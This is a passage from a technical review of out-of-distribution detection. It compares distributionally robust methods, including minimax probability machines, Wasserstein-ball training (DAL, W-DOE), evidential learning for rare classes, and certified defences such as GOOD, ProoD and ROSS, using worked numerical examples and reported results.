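$$D^2=(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

With $d$ features, $D^2$ averages $d$ under every distribution in the set, so the probability that $D$ reaches $r$ is at most $d/r^2$. In two dimensions, keeping 95% of the data requires $2/r^2=0.05$, which gives a radius of 6.3. For a Gaussian, a radius of 2.4 is enough. The robust ellipse covers 6.7 times the area of the Gaussian one, and it accepts any unknown input that lands in the extra space. With 100 features, the robust radius is 44.7 and the Gaussian radius is 11.2.

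Enlarging the uncertainty set can only push such a boundary outwards, because the region has to hold its share of the data under more distributions. A larger set therefore guards against false alarms but admits more unknown inputs. It may also admit inputs that should be accepted, such as a cat photographed with an unfamiliar camera. The guarantee limits false alarms but not misses. *Distributionally Robust Learning* reports a related criticism, that uncertainty sets defined by moments such as the mean and covariance give overly conservative solutions.

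Kwok and colleagues found the minimax machine too cautious in practice, since it missed many outliers. They built an opposite version, which requires only that the *most favourable* distribution in the set keep a share $\alpha$ inside the region. With $\alpha$ at 95%, this moves the threshold from 4.36 standard deviations below the average score to 0.23 above it, so the detector rejects many known inputs. Their compromise puts the threshold midway between the two, at 2.06 standard deviations below the average. For Gaussian scores, that keeps 98% of known inputs, but the worst-case guarantee falls to 81%. On four datasets, the original machine had the fewest false alarms and the most misses, the favourable-case version had the reverse, and the compromise fell between them.

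All three versions rank inputs identically, because they differ only in the threshold. Kwok and colleagues point out that they share one ROC curve, so they have the same AUROC and the same FPR95 if its threshold comes from the test data. Robustness to the shape of the distribution therefore supplies a threshold with a guarantee, but does not make known and unknown inputs easier to tell apart. A designer with plenty of held-out photographs could instead set the threshold at the fifth percentile of their scores, which needs no Chebyshev inequality but offers no protection if the distribution later changes shape.

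### Uncertainty about the mean and covariance

The guarantee assumes that the mean and covariance are exactly right, though in practice both are estimates. Lanckriet and colleagues observe that with two classes the estimation errors seem to cancel to some extent, whereas with one class they move the boundary directly. They therefore add a second layer of robustness. The true mean may lie anywhere in an ellipsoid of size $\nu$ around its estimate $\hat\mu$, and the true covariance anywhere within a distance $\rho$ of its estimate $\hat\Sigma$. The condition becomes

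$$a^\top\hat\mu-b\;\ge\;(\kappa+\nu)\sqrt{a^\top(\hat\Sigma+\rho I)a}.$$

Uncertainty about the mean has the same effect as a larger $\kappa$, so it moves only the threshold. Uncertainty about the covariance also changes the weights $a$, and therefore the order in which the detector ranks inputs. Adding $\rho I$ is a standard way to stabilise the inverse of an estimated covariance matrix. In their experiments, setting $\rho$ to zero produced few misses but very many false alarms.

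For those experiments, Lanckriet and colleagues took four two-class datasets and treated each class in turn as the known data. They trained on 80% of the known class and tested on the rest together with the other class, averaging over 30 random splits. They tuned $\rho$ by cross-validation and set $\nu$ to zero. The results show how far the promised limit on false alarms, $1-\alpha$, can be from the measured rate:

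| Known class | $\alpha$ | Promised limit on false alarms | Measured false alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar, second class | 0.95 | 5% | 29.7% | 19.1% |
| Twonorm (artificial data), first class | 0.60 | 40% | 4.5% | 36.9% |
| Breast cancer, second class | 0.14 | 86% | 1.9% | 5.9% |
| Heart disease, second class | 0.01 | 99% | 15.9% | 56.9% |

The limit held on every dataset except the sonar data, where the measured rate was about six times the limit. On the others, the limit was so loose that a user had to ask for a very weak guarantee to get a useful detector. On the breast cancer data, for example, the right setting for few false alarms guaranteed keeping only 14% of known inputs, which a user would be unlikely to guess.

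The minimax machine did well compared with other detectors, including the single-class support vector machine that Schoelkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999) proposed in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*. The support vector machine estimates a function that is positive on a region holding a chosen share of the data and negative elsewhere. On the second sonar class, at one pair of matched settings, the minimax machine missed 10.0% of outliers with 37.4% false alarms, and the support vector machine missed 15.7% with 41.3%. On the first twonorm class, the two performed almost equally well. On the second twonorm class, with about 12% false alarms each, the minimax machine missed 16.9% of outliers and the support vector machine missed 35.9%.

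Another method in the comparison was an ordinary two-class support vector machine with artificial outliers, drawn uniformly from a box around the known data. It beat the minimax machine on one breast cancer class, missing 0.9% of outliers and rejecting 4.3% of known inputs, against 1.8% and 5.9%. On the other class, with one of its settings, it missed 89.2% of outliers and still rejected 38.2% of known inputs. Lanckriet and colleagues argue that suitable artificial outliers are hard to specify in high dimensions, which is a reason to describe the known data alone.

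### Outliers in a regression sample

A Wasserstein ball can also be used to describe normal data. In *A Robust Learning Algorithm for Regression Models Using Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Chen and Paschalidis are motivated by the problem of finding patients who received abnormally high doses of radiation in CT scans. A high dose may be appropriate for a large patient or a long examination, so they fit a regression plane that predicts the dose from the characteristics of the patient and the scan, and flag patients whose dose is too far from it. If the plane predicts a dose of 10 units with a noise level of 2, a dose of 18 is four noise levels too high, and a cut-off of three noise levels would flag it.

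The difficulty is that the abnormal cases are already in the data used to fit the plane. As *Distributionally Robust Learning* illustrates, ordinary least squares tilts the line towards such points, which makes new outliers harder to spot as well. Chen and Paschalidis instead minimise the worst average absolute error over a Wasserstein ball around the sample. With Euclidean distance, the problem relaxes to

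$$\min_\beta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N|y_i-x_i^\top\beta|\;+\;\rho\sqrt{1+\|\beta\|_2^2}.$$

Moving a point one unit changes its error by at most $\sqrt{1+\|\beta\|_2^2}$, so an average movement of $\rho$ raises the average error by at most the second term. Minimizing the worst-case error therefore penalizes steep planes.

They first tested how accurate the plane stays when the training data contain outliers. In one simulation, each training set had 100 points with 20 predictors, and each point had a 30% chance of being an outlier. Outliers had their predictors shifted by about five units and their response by five times the noise level. On clean test points, the Wasserstein method with Euclidean distance was generally the best of several regression methods by all four measures of accuracy. When only a few predictors mattered, however, Euclidean distance could lead to very large estimation errors,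 and a distance that counts only the largest coordinate worked much better. The user therefore needs to know something about the data to choose the transport cost.

To test outlier detection, Chen and Paschalidis generated an unlabelled mixture of normal and abnormal points with 30 normally distributed predictors. They report a much higher area under the ROC curve for their robust method than for M-estimation, an older technique that reduces the influence of points with large errors. This is good evidence that robust fitting can expose outliers within a sample.

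The residual test is less informative about unknown inputs at test time, because a residual can be computed only if the response has been measured. The hospital knows what dose each patient received, but a photograph doesn't come with its correct label, and for an X-ray none of the ten animal labels is correct. The two tasks also differ in which cases count as abnormal. A patient of extraordinary build whose dose lies near the plane passes the residual test, but a detector of unknown inputs should flag this patient if nobody similar appears in the training data. A patient of ordinary build with an excessive dose fails the residual test, but the detector should accept this patient because the input is familiar.

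### Rare classes that look unknown

Known data can be hard to describe when some classes have few examples. Suppose the animal photographs include only a handful of birds. A network trained on so few may assign as much uncertainty to a new bird as to a fox, and a threshold strict enough to reject foxes will then reject birds too. Sapkota and Yu (2023), in *Adaptive Robust Evidential Optimization for Open Set Detection from Imbalanced Data*, try to prevent these false alarms with DRO around the known data.

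Their detector uses evidential learning, in which the network produces a non-negative amount of evidence $e_c$ for each of $C$ classes. The uncertainty score is

$$u=\frac{C}{\sum_{c=1}^{C}(e_c+1)}.$$

With five classes and no evidence for any of them, the uncertainty $u$ is 1. A clear photograph of a ship with 45 units of evidence has an uncertainty of $5/50=0.1$. If a bird gets 5 units and a fox that resembles a known class gets 7.5, their uncertainties are 0.5 and 0.4, so no threshold can accept the bird and reject the fox.

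DRO should raise the evidence for birds by giving poorly learned examples more weight. Sapkota and Yu use a Kullback–Leibler ball in a penalised form, where a parameter $\lambda$ replaces the radius. The worst-case weight of example $n$, with loss $\ell_n$, is

$$p_n=\frac{e^{\ell_n/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\lambda}}.$$

If nine photographs each have a loss of 0.2 and a tenth, of a bird, has a loss of 1.2, the weights are almost equal at $\lambda=100$, where the bird's is 10%. The bird's weight rises to 23% at $\lambda=1$ and 86% at $\lambda=0.25$. A smaller $\lambda$ corresponds to a larger ball, and as $\lambda$ approaches 0, all the weight goes to the example with the highest loss.

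That creates two problems. Early in training, a large ball gives typical examples too little weight before the network has learned what they have in common. The hardest examples may also be unusual images from common classes, such as a truck photographed from an odd angle, so the extra weight may not go to birds at all.

Sapkota and Yu address the first problem by starting with a small ball and enlarging it during training, on a schedule that mixes a cosine curve with an exponential one. To find a good mixture, they train several models in parallel, score them on known validation data, and repeatedly replace the worst with altered copies of the best. For the second problem, they use the class labels to gradually increase the rare class's total weight to an even share, which is 20% with five classes.

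They tested the method on five image datasets with a small convolutional network. From CIFAR-10, for instance, they kept aeroplanes, cars, birds, ships and trucks as known classes, cut the birds to 30% of the size of the others, and used the five remaining classes as unknown inputs. Their main measure was mean average precision, which is high when the inputs with the highest uncertainty are mostly unknown ones:

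| Dataset | Evidential learning alone | With oversampling of the rare class | With ordinary DRO | With the adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.4 | 54.2 | 57.9 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.0 | 52.8 | 50.8 | 57.5 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 55.9 | 57.9 | 55.7 | 62.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 87.3 | 75.4 | 63.3 | 90.8 |
| Architectural elements | 50.2 | 52.2 | 42.3 | 53.2 |

Ordinary DRO scored below the same model without DRO on all five datasets, though the difference on ImageNet was negligible. It also scored lower in five further tests with other unknown inputs. This is partly because it learned the known classes badly. On CIFAR-10, its average precision for telling the known classes apart was 27.2, compared with 55.4 without DRO and 54.7 with the adaptive method.

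The adaptive method had the highest score in all ten tests with unknown inputs, but its advantage depended on the schedule, the data and the metric. With the exponential schedule alone, it scored 61.6 on CIFAR-10, slightly worse than evidential learning without DRO. When two classes in the known data were cut to 6% and 3%, its lead on CIFAR-10 shrank to 1.5 points. By AUROC, it lost one comparison, 74.3% to 77.7%, in which the unknown inputs were ten classes from CIFAR-100. With living things from CIFAR-100 as the known data, its AUROC was only 55.5%, not far above random scoring.

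Sapkota and Yu also compared the adaptive method with one that trains on surrogate outliers. On the main CIFAR-10 test, the surrogate method scored 72.9 with indoor scenes, about the same as the adaptive method, and 70.7 with flowers. On CIFAR-100 it scored 55.7 and 54.0, respectively, a little below the adaptive method's 57.5. A description of the known data can therefore compete with surrogates when some known classes are rare. The experiments do not separate the effect of the growing ball from that of the extra weight on the rare class, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from DRO.

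### Corrupted training data

Misfiled examples attract worst-case weight among known data, just as stray cat photographs do among surrogate outliers. If the tenth photograph in the example were an X-ray misfiled as a bird, also with a loss of 1.2, it would get the same 86% of the weight. Training would then push the network to find evidence for "bird" in X-rays, which a detector should avoid. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, warn that f-divergence methods may amplify the harm from corrupted data in this way.

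The minimax probability machine is vulnerable in another way, because a distant point inflates the covariance. If 99 photographs have an average score of 20 and a standard deviation of 1, adding one corrupted photograph that scores 50 raises the average only to 20.3 but the standard deviation to 3.15. The threshold for keeping 95% then drops from 15.6 to 6.6, so an X-ray with a score of 10 is accepted.

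Researchers disagree about whether a Wasserstein ball helps with outliers. Chen and Paschalidis argue that it does, because the ball includes distributions that give the outliers very little probability. But the ball must be large enough to include those distributions. If 1% of the data lie 100 units from where they belong, the clean distribution is at a distance of about 1 from the observed one. A ball of that radius also contains distributions in which every good point has moved by one unit, so training must guard against many irrelevant changes. Nietert and colleagues state that in some simple regression problems, arbitrarily corrupting a fixed share of the data can make the excess error of ordinary Wasserstein DRO grow without limit. This is compatible with Chen and Paschalidis's simulations, in which the outliers were only moderately displaced.

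Nietert and colleagues respond by changing the distance. Theirs ignores the fraction $\varepsilon$ of probability that is most expensive to transport and measures the rest as usual. In the example, with $\varepsilon=0.01$, the distance between the clean and the corrupted data falls from 1 to 0. Used alone, this distance would let the worst distribution place 1% of its probability anywhere at all, so they also require every distribution in the set to satisfy a condition such as a bounded covariance. For the best model's loss, let $L$ be the largest change per unit of movement. With $d$ features and covariance bounded by the identity matrix, the trained model's error on clean data exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times

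$$L\left(\rho+\sqrt{d\,\varepsilon}\right).$$

The second term accounts for corruption and grows with the number of features. If the loss depends on the data only through a few linear combinations of features, Nietert and colleagues can replace some of the term's dependence on the number of features with dependence on the number of combinations.

Li and colleagues object to putting corruption inside the uncertainty set. Corruption happens before training and distribution shift happens after it, and a set that covers both treats bad training points much as if they were part of the test distribution. They therefore model the two separately. An adversary may inspect the clean sample and replace a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it, while the Wasserstein ball is centred on the clean distribution, which the learner never sees. Their algorithm first converts the worst-case problem into ordinary training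 with a penalty, as in the regression example. It then replaces the plain averages in one of its update steps with robust estimates of the mean, which a small share of extreme points cannot move far.

If the clean data have bounded covariance and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data is corrupted, the resulting error in the worst-case objective is of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, regardless of the number of features $d$. The amount of data required grows roughly as $d/\varepsilon$. With 1% corruption and 100 features, $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is 0.1 and the term $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$ is 1, though the two bounds measure somewhat different errors and leave out constants.

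The guarantee from Li and colleagues covers linear predictors with convex losses, which excludes deep networks such as the one Sapkota and Yu trained. Both guarantees also concern the average loss on a prediction task, so neither covers how well a detector will reject X-rays. Rare known classes pose a further difficulty. These methods use the mean and covariance to limit the influence of corrupted points, but a small group of genuine examples far from the rest can affect both in the same way. If birds make up 3% of the photographs and lie far from the other animals in feature space, a method that allows for 5% corruption may discount all of them, and the detector may then reject birds as unknown. Sapkota and Yu avoid this by using class labels to decide which examples get more weight, but this also gives more weight to an X-ray mislabelled as a bird.

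## The case for a Wasserstein ball around surrogate outliers

A robust description of the known data can limit false alarms, but it gives no guarantee about misses. In their paper on augmented distributions, Wang and colleagues try to reduce misses by putting a Wasserstein ball around the surrogate outliers instead, a method they call Distributional-Augmented OOD Learning (DAL).

### The gap that outlier exposure leaves

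Let $P_{\text{new}}$ be the distribution of unknown inputs at test time. Let $R_{\text{in}}(\theta)$ be the average classification loss on known data, and let $R_{\text{sur}}(\theta)$ and $R_{\text{new}}(\theta)$ be the average outlier-exposure loss on surrogates and on unknown inputs, respectively. A designer wants $R_{\text{in}}+\lambda R_{\text{new}}$ to be low. Outlier exposure minimises $R_{\text{in}}+\lambda R_{\text{sur}}$ instead, because nobody has a sample from $P_{\text{new}}$.

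The two totals are close if the outlier loss changes gradually across input space. DAL's analysis assumes that this loss is Lipschitz, meaning that some constant $L$ satisfies

$$|\ell_{\text{OE}}(\theta;x)-\ell_{\text{OE}}(\theta;x')|\le L\,c(x,x')$$

for every pair of inputs. Now transport the surrogates onto the unknown inputs by the cheapest plan. The average distance is $W_c(P_{\text{new}},P_{\text{sur}})$, and each unit of distance raises the loss by at most $L$. For the parameters $\hat\theta$ that outlier exposure selects, this gives

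$$R_{\text{in}}(\hat\theta)+\lambda R_{\text{new}}(\hat\theta)\;\le\;\min_\theta\big[R_{\text{in}}(\theta)+\lambda R_{\text{sur}}(\theta)\big]+\lambda L\,W_c(P_{\text{new}},P_{\text{sur}})+\text{sampling error}.$$

If $L$ is 0.5 and the X-rays lie six units from the surrogates, the average loss on the X-rays may exceed that on the surrogates by as much as 3. Wang and colleagues measure the outlier loss from its lowest value, so a uniform prediction has zero loss. With ten classes, a prediction that gives one class 90% has a loss of at least 1.76. A model could therefore confidently label every X-ray as an animal without the gap exceeding 3.

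### What the ball adds

DAL's remedy starts from a lemma about a Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ around the surrogate distribution $P_{\text{sur}}$. If $P_{\text{new}}$ lies inside the ball, the worst-case loss over the ball is at least the loss on $P_{\text{new}}$. If $P_{\text{new}}$ lies outside, the ball still contains a mixture that draws a share $\rho/W_c(P_{\text{new}},P_{\text{sur}})$ of its inputs from $P_{\text{new}}$ and the rest from $P_{\text{sur}}$. In the example with a distance of six, a radius of four gives a mixture of two thirds X-rays and one third surrogates. This mixture is four units from the surrogates and two units from the X-rays.

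A model with a low worst-case loss over the ball has a low loss on this mixture too. The Lipschitz condition then has to bridge only the remaining two units. Define

$$R_\rho(\theta)=\sup_{W_c(Q,P_{\text{sur}})\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim Q}\,\ell_{\text{OE}}(\theta;x').$$

Theorem 3 of the DAL paper concerns the parameters $\hat\theta$ that exactly minimise the robust objective on $n$ known examples and $m$ surrogates. It requires both losses to have an upper limit, the cost $c$ to be a continuous metric, and the outlier loss to be $L$-Lipschitz with respect to $c$. Then, with probability at least $1-4e^{-t}$,

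$$R_{\text{in}}(\hat\theta)+\lambda R_{\text{new}}(\hat\theta)\;\le\;\min_\theta\big[R_{\text{in}}(\theta)+\lambda R_\rho(\theta)\big]+\lambda L\max\{W_c(P_{\text{new}},P_{\text{sur}})-\rho,\,0\}+\epsilon(n,m;t).$$

The minimum on the right is the lowest total that any model in the class can reach on the worst distribution in the ball. It rises with the radius because the model must give low-confidence predictions on more inputs, eventually including known ones. The middle term is the distance the ball doesn't cover, multiplied by the steepness of the loss. The last term, $\epsilon$, is the sampling error. It is larger for more flexible models, and under suitable conditions it shrinks like $1/\sqrt n+1/\sqrt m$. One part of it scales as $1/(\rho\sqrt m)$, so cutting the radius to a tenth makes that part ten times larger.

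A smaller middle term helps only if the minimum rises by less than the middle term falls. Here we ignore sampling error, set $\lambda$ to 1 and hold the classification loss constant. If ordinary outlier exposure leaves a surrogate loss of 0.1, its bound for the X-rays is $0.1+0.5\times6=3.1$. With a radius of four, a robust model whose worst-case loss is 0.6 has a bound of $0.6+0.5\times2=1.6$. If its worst-case loss were 2.1, the bound would be 3.1 again, and the ball would give no improvement. The bound can't be higher than that, because even the ordinary model's loss rises by at most $0.5\times4=2$ within the ball. The bound improves only if training makes the loss rise more slowly around the surrogates than $L$ allows.

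Nobody can check in advance whether the radius $\rho$ is large enough, because the distance to future inputs is unknown. Wang and colleagues choose $\rho$ from five values between 0.01 and 100, using validation data held out from the known and surrogate data, and settle on 10 for both of their main benchmarks. That value works on surrogates, but it therefore doesn't estimate how far away the unknown inputs are.

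The theorem also concerns an average. With ten classes, an average loss of 0.176 on unknown inputs implies that the classifier assigns a probability of 90% or more to any one class for at most one in ten of them, since the loss on each such input is at least 1.76. But if X-rays make up only 1% of the unknown inputs, the classifier could label all of them "frog" with 90% confidence, and this would add less than 0.02 to the average.

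### From distributions to single points

Wasserstein duality turns the search for the worst distribution into a search for one bad point near each surrogate:

$$R_\rho(\theta)=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\left\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{sur}}}\sup_{x'}\big[\ell_{\text{OE}}(\theta;x')-\gamma\,c(x',x)\big]\right\}$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the penalty per unit of distance. For each surrogate $x$, the inner search maximizes the loss at a new point $x'$ minus the penalty for moving there from $x$. The larger $\gamma$ is, the closer $x'$ stays to $x$. The term $\gamma\rho$ adds back the penalty for the movement that the ball allows.

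For instance, let every surrogate have a loss of 0.2 where it stands, and let the highest loss at distances of one, two, three and four units be 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5, with no further rise beyond that. With a radius of two, four different prices give these results:

| Price $\gamma$ | Best distance to move | Loss minus price paid | Total with $\gamma\rho$ added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.60 |
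| 0.50 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| 0.30 | 2 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 0.15 | 3 | 0.95 | 1.25 |

The lowest total is 1.20, which is exactly the loss when every surrogate moves two units. At that price, the points use up the whole radius and no more. This suggests how to find the price during training. If the points move further than $\rho$ on average, raise it, and if they move less, lower it. DAL uses the update

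$$\gamma\leftarrow\gamma-\beta\big(\rho-\text{average distance moved}\big),$$

where $\beta$ is a small step size, and keeps the result between zero and a fixed maximum. At a price of 0.15 the points move three units, so with a step size of 0.01 the price rises to 0.16.

### What the algorithm searches

In practice, DAL displaces each surrogate's learned features rather than its pixels. The network computes these features from the image, and its last layer uses them to compute the class scores. DAL measures distance as the sum of the absolute changes in the features. It starts from a tiny random displacement and takes ten gradient steps that raise the outlier loss minus a penalty for the displacement. It then updates $\gamma$ once and trains the network to classify known images correctly and to give flat predictions on the displaced features. This takes much less computation than changing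 pixels, because the search involves only the last layer.

It also differs from the problem in the theorem, where the distance $c$ is fixed in advance. The distance between learned features changes with every update of the network. A network with rectified linear units could double all its features and halve the weights of its last layer. Its predictions would stay the same but every distance would double, so a ball of radius 10 would reach only half as far. In principle, training can therefore lower the worst-case loss by spreading the features out, without reducing the classifier's confidence on new inputs.

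Some of the displaced features that the search produces correspond to no image, so training against them may serve no purpose. The dual also requires the true worst point near each surrogate, but ten gradient steps may stop at a local maximum. If the search finds a loss of 0.6 and a worse point has a loss of 1.4, the program underestimates the worst case and the bound no longer applies. Wang and colleagues report that DAL outperforms plain outlier exposure on average on standard benchmarks, but their theorem doesn't guarantee that result for the networks they trained.

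### How W-DOE extends the guarantee

Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *W-DOE*, combine a Wasserstein ball with the earlier method of implicit outlier transformation. That method had searched for bad outliers without a limit on distance, which made training unstable. The new version, Wasserstein Distribution-agnostic Outlier Exposure, adds a penalty on distance. Where DAL minimises the worst loss over the ball, W-DOE minimises the worst *regret*:

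$$\sup_{W(Q,P_{\text{sur}})\le\rho}\Big[R_Q(\theta)-\inf_{\theta'}R_Q(\theta')\Big]$$

Here $R_Q$ is the average outlier loss under $Q$, and regret is the part of that loss that better parameters could remove. If the model's loss is 1.0 on a distribution where the lowest possible loss is 0.9, its regret is 0.1. If its loss is 0.6 on another distribution where the lowest possible is 0.1, its regret is 0.5, even though its loss is lower. Wang and colleagues prefer regret because it focuses training on distributions where the model can still improve.

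Their Theorem 5 bounds the same total as DAL's. With $R_{\text{W}}$ for the classification loss plus $\lambda$ times the worst regret, and with high probability,

$$R_{\text{in}}(\hat\theta)+\lambda R_{\text{new}}(\hat\theta)\le\min_\theta R_{\text{W}}(\theta;\rho)+\lambda L\max\{W(P_{\text{new}},P_{\text{sur}})-\rho,0\}+\frac{(2+4\lambda)\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{\min\{m,n\}}}+\inf_\theta R_{\text{new}}(\theta).$$

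The final term is the lowest loss that any model could have on the unknown inputs, which Wang and colleagues describe as typically negligible for large networks. Their outlier loss is zero on every distribution for a network whose output weights are all zero, because that network gives a flat prediction for every input. The final term is therefore zero, and so is the amount that regret subtracts. Exact regret then equals the loss, and apart from the sampling error the guarantee has the same content as DAL's. The two methods differ in practice because W-DOE estimates regret from a gradient instead of computing it.

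The theorem assumes that the losses are bounded and Lipschitz, and that the model's Rademacher complexity, its capacity to fit random noise, falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. Wang and colleagues argue that these conditions hold when images and weights have limited size. Those limits make the Lipschitz constant $L$ finite, but it can still be very large. If each of ten layers can double a small change, $L$ can be as large as 1,024 times the steepness of the loss itself. With so large an $L$, even a small uncovered distance gives a bound far above any loss the model would plausibly have, so the theorem is informative only if the ball reaches the unknown inputs or comes extremely close.

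The algorithm differs from the theorem in other ways too. The ball is defined by plain distance, but the search penalises squared distance, using a weight that the user sets beforehand. The user therefore never chooses a radius, and the average movement depends on that weight. W-DOE also makes one change to the network's parameters to raise the estimated regret over a whole batch, rather than moving each outlier separately. This shared change cannot send one surrogate towards the cats and another towards the horses, as the worst distribution in the ball might.

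A one-dimensional simulation shows the idea in its cleanest form. Wang and colleagues draw known data from a Gaussian with mean −2.5 and unknown inputs from one with mean 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The surrogates have the same spread and a mean of 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5. The detector accepts everything to the left of a boundary halfway between the known and surrogate means, and worst-case training moves that boundary left by $\rho$. Their settings imply the following miss rates:

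| Mean of surrogates | Radius | Boundary | Unknown inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 2% |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0.0 | 16% |
| 3.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 3.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 27% |
| 3.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 12% |
| 3.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 4% |

More distant surrogates cause more misses, and a larger radius prevents many of them. But the simulation places the unknown inputs between the known data and the surrogates, where moving the boundary is bound to help. If the unknown inputs were at −6, on the far side of the known data, the detector would miss all of them in every row. A ball centered at 3.5 would need a radius of 9.5 to contain them, and the known data are only six units away.

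### When each outlier may move only a little

A Wasserstein ball limits only the average movement. A stricter version gives every outlier its own small limit $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{in}}}\,\ell_{\text{CE}}(\theta;x,y)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim P_{\text{sur}}}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell_{\text{OE}}(\theta;x'+\delta)$$

The notation $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. With $\varepsilon=8/255$, each value may change by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels, which a person would barely notice. Every distribution reachable this way also lies in a Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ defined with the same distance, but the ball contains many others. The stricter set therefore covers less of input space, but it offers protection for each outlier instead of for the average.

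The usual reason for wanting this is to defend against an attacker, who might adjust an X-ray pixel by pixel until the animal classifier accepts it as a frog. ATOM, which Chen, Li and colleagues proposed in 2021, counters such attacks by combining outlier mining with adversarial training. Mining picks the surrogates that are hard for the current model to reject, such as the foxes in the earlier example. ATOM then uses an attack to alter them within the limit and trains the model to reject the altered versions.

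ATOM provides no certificate of robustness, because its training guards only against the alterations that its attack finds. If the attack raises the confidence on a fox to 30%, another alteration within the same limit might raise it to 80%. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, point out that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and requires retraining the model. A survey, *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), adds that including outliers in adversarial training may make a network generalise worse on known data.

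### Certified ceilings on confidence

In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf and colleagues (2020) replace the attack with a proven upper bound on the classifier's confidence that holds for every image within $\varepsilon$ of a given outlier. Their method, GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), trains the network to lower that bound.

They compute it by interval bound propagation, which carries a lower and an upper limit for each number through the network. If one pixel value $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another, $b$, between 0.1 and 0.3, then $2a-b$ lies between $0.8-0.3=0.5$ and $1.2-0.1=1.1$. Repeating this for every unit in every layer ends with an upper limit $u_{kj}$ on how far the score of class $k$ can exceed that of class $j$, with $u_{kk}=0$. The softmax formula then gives

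$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}p_\theta(k\mid x+\delta)\;\le\;\frac{1}{\sum_j e^{-u_{kj}}}.$$

With ten classes and a limit of 0.5 on each of the nine differences, the confidence in class $k$ is at most about 15% for every image in the region. If the limits are 5, the upper bound is 94%, which is useless to a detector even if the actual confidence never exceeds 20%.

Interval bounds are often loose because they treat quantities that move together as if they were independent. For example, $a-a$ is always zero, but if $a$ lies in an interval of width 0.2, interval arithmetic only places the difference between −0.2 and 0.2. This slack accumulates over layers. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that on harder datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the bound on score differences could be several orders of magnitude larger than the loss on known data, which makes it difficult to minimise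 both at once.

A later method, ProoD, avoids part of this conflict. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) trains a separate network to distinguish known data from outliers, certifies only that network, and combines it with an ordinary classifier. If $q(x)$ is the certified network's probability that an input is known, the combined prediction is

$$p(k\mid x)=q(x)\,p_{\text{class}}(k\mid x)+\frac{1-q(x)}{K}.$$

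If $q$ is certified to be at most 5%, the confidence is therefore at most $0.05+0.95/10=14.5\%$, however high the ordinary classifier's confidence is. ProoD certifies such limits around outliers with almost no loss of accuracy on known data or of ordinary detection performance.

### Smoothing with random noise

Another route to certificates adds random noise to the input and lets the classifier vote over many noisy copies. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) gives the standard result. If the winning class has at least a share $p_A$ of the votes, the runner-up has at most $p_B$, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, then the winner stays the same within a distance

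$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability to a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma=0.25$ and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.32 in Euclidean distance. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a small colour image, this is a change of about 1.5 brightness levels each.

That certificate applies to whatever label the classifier assigns, even a wrong one. If 90% of the noisy copies of an X-ray are classified as "frog", the certificate guarantees that slightly altered versions of the X-ray will also be classified as "frog". A detector instead needs a guarantee that the score of an unknown input stays low.

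Stoica and colleagues apply noise to the detection score itself. Their method, ROSS, works with a trained network and any existing score. It makes 25 noisy copies of the input and takes the median of their scores, $s_{\text{med}}$, as well as the median absolute deviation $d$, a measure of how much the scores vary. The final score is

$$s_{\text{ROSS}}=\min(s_{95},s_{\text{med}})+\max(0,\,s_{\text{med}}-s_{95})\left(1+\frac{0.05}{d}\right).$$

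95% of held-out known inputs score above the cut-off $s_{95}$. An input whose median score is below the cut-off keeps that score, and one whose median is above it gets a bonus that grows as the deviation shrinks. If the cut-off is 0.6, a photograph with a median of 0.9 and a deviation of 0.05 scores $0.6+0.3\times2=1.2$. An X-ray with a median of 0.8 and a deviation of 0.2 scores $0.6+0.2\times1.25=0.85$.

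To test the method, Stoica and colleagues attacked detectors for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over several sets of unknown inputs. One attack raised the scores of unknown inputs to get them accepted. ROSS improved both the maximum softmax score and a score based on the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries:

| AUROC under attack | 2 levels per pixel value | 4 levels | 8 levels |
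|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax score | 57.8% | 25.1% | 3.8% |
| The same with ROSS | 77.7% | 70.0% | 52.7% |
| Boundary distance | 69.5% | 43.5% | 17.9% |
| The same with ROSS | 81.0% | 74.6% | 58.8% |

At eight levels, an attacked outlier almost always outscored a real known image under the plain softmax score. ROSS ranked the two correctly only slightly more often than chance. Its results were similar when the attack instead lowered the scores of known images. PRO, a rival method, alters each input to reduce the model's confidence before scoring it. It withstood the second attack fairly well, with an AUROC of 54.1% at eight levels, but fell to 19.6% under the first.

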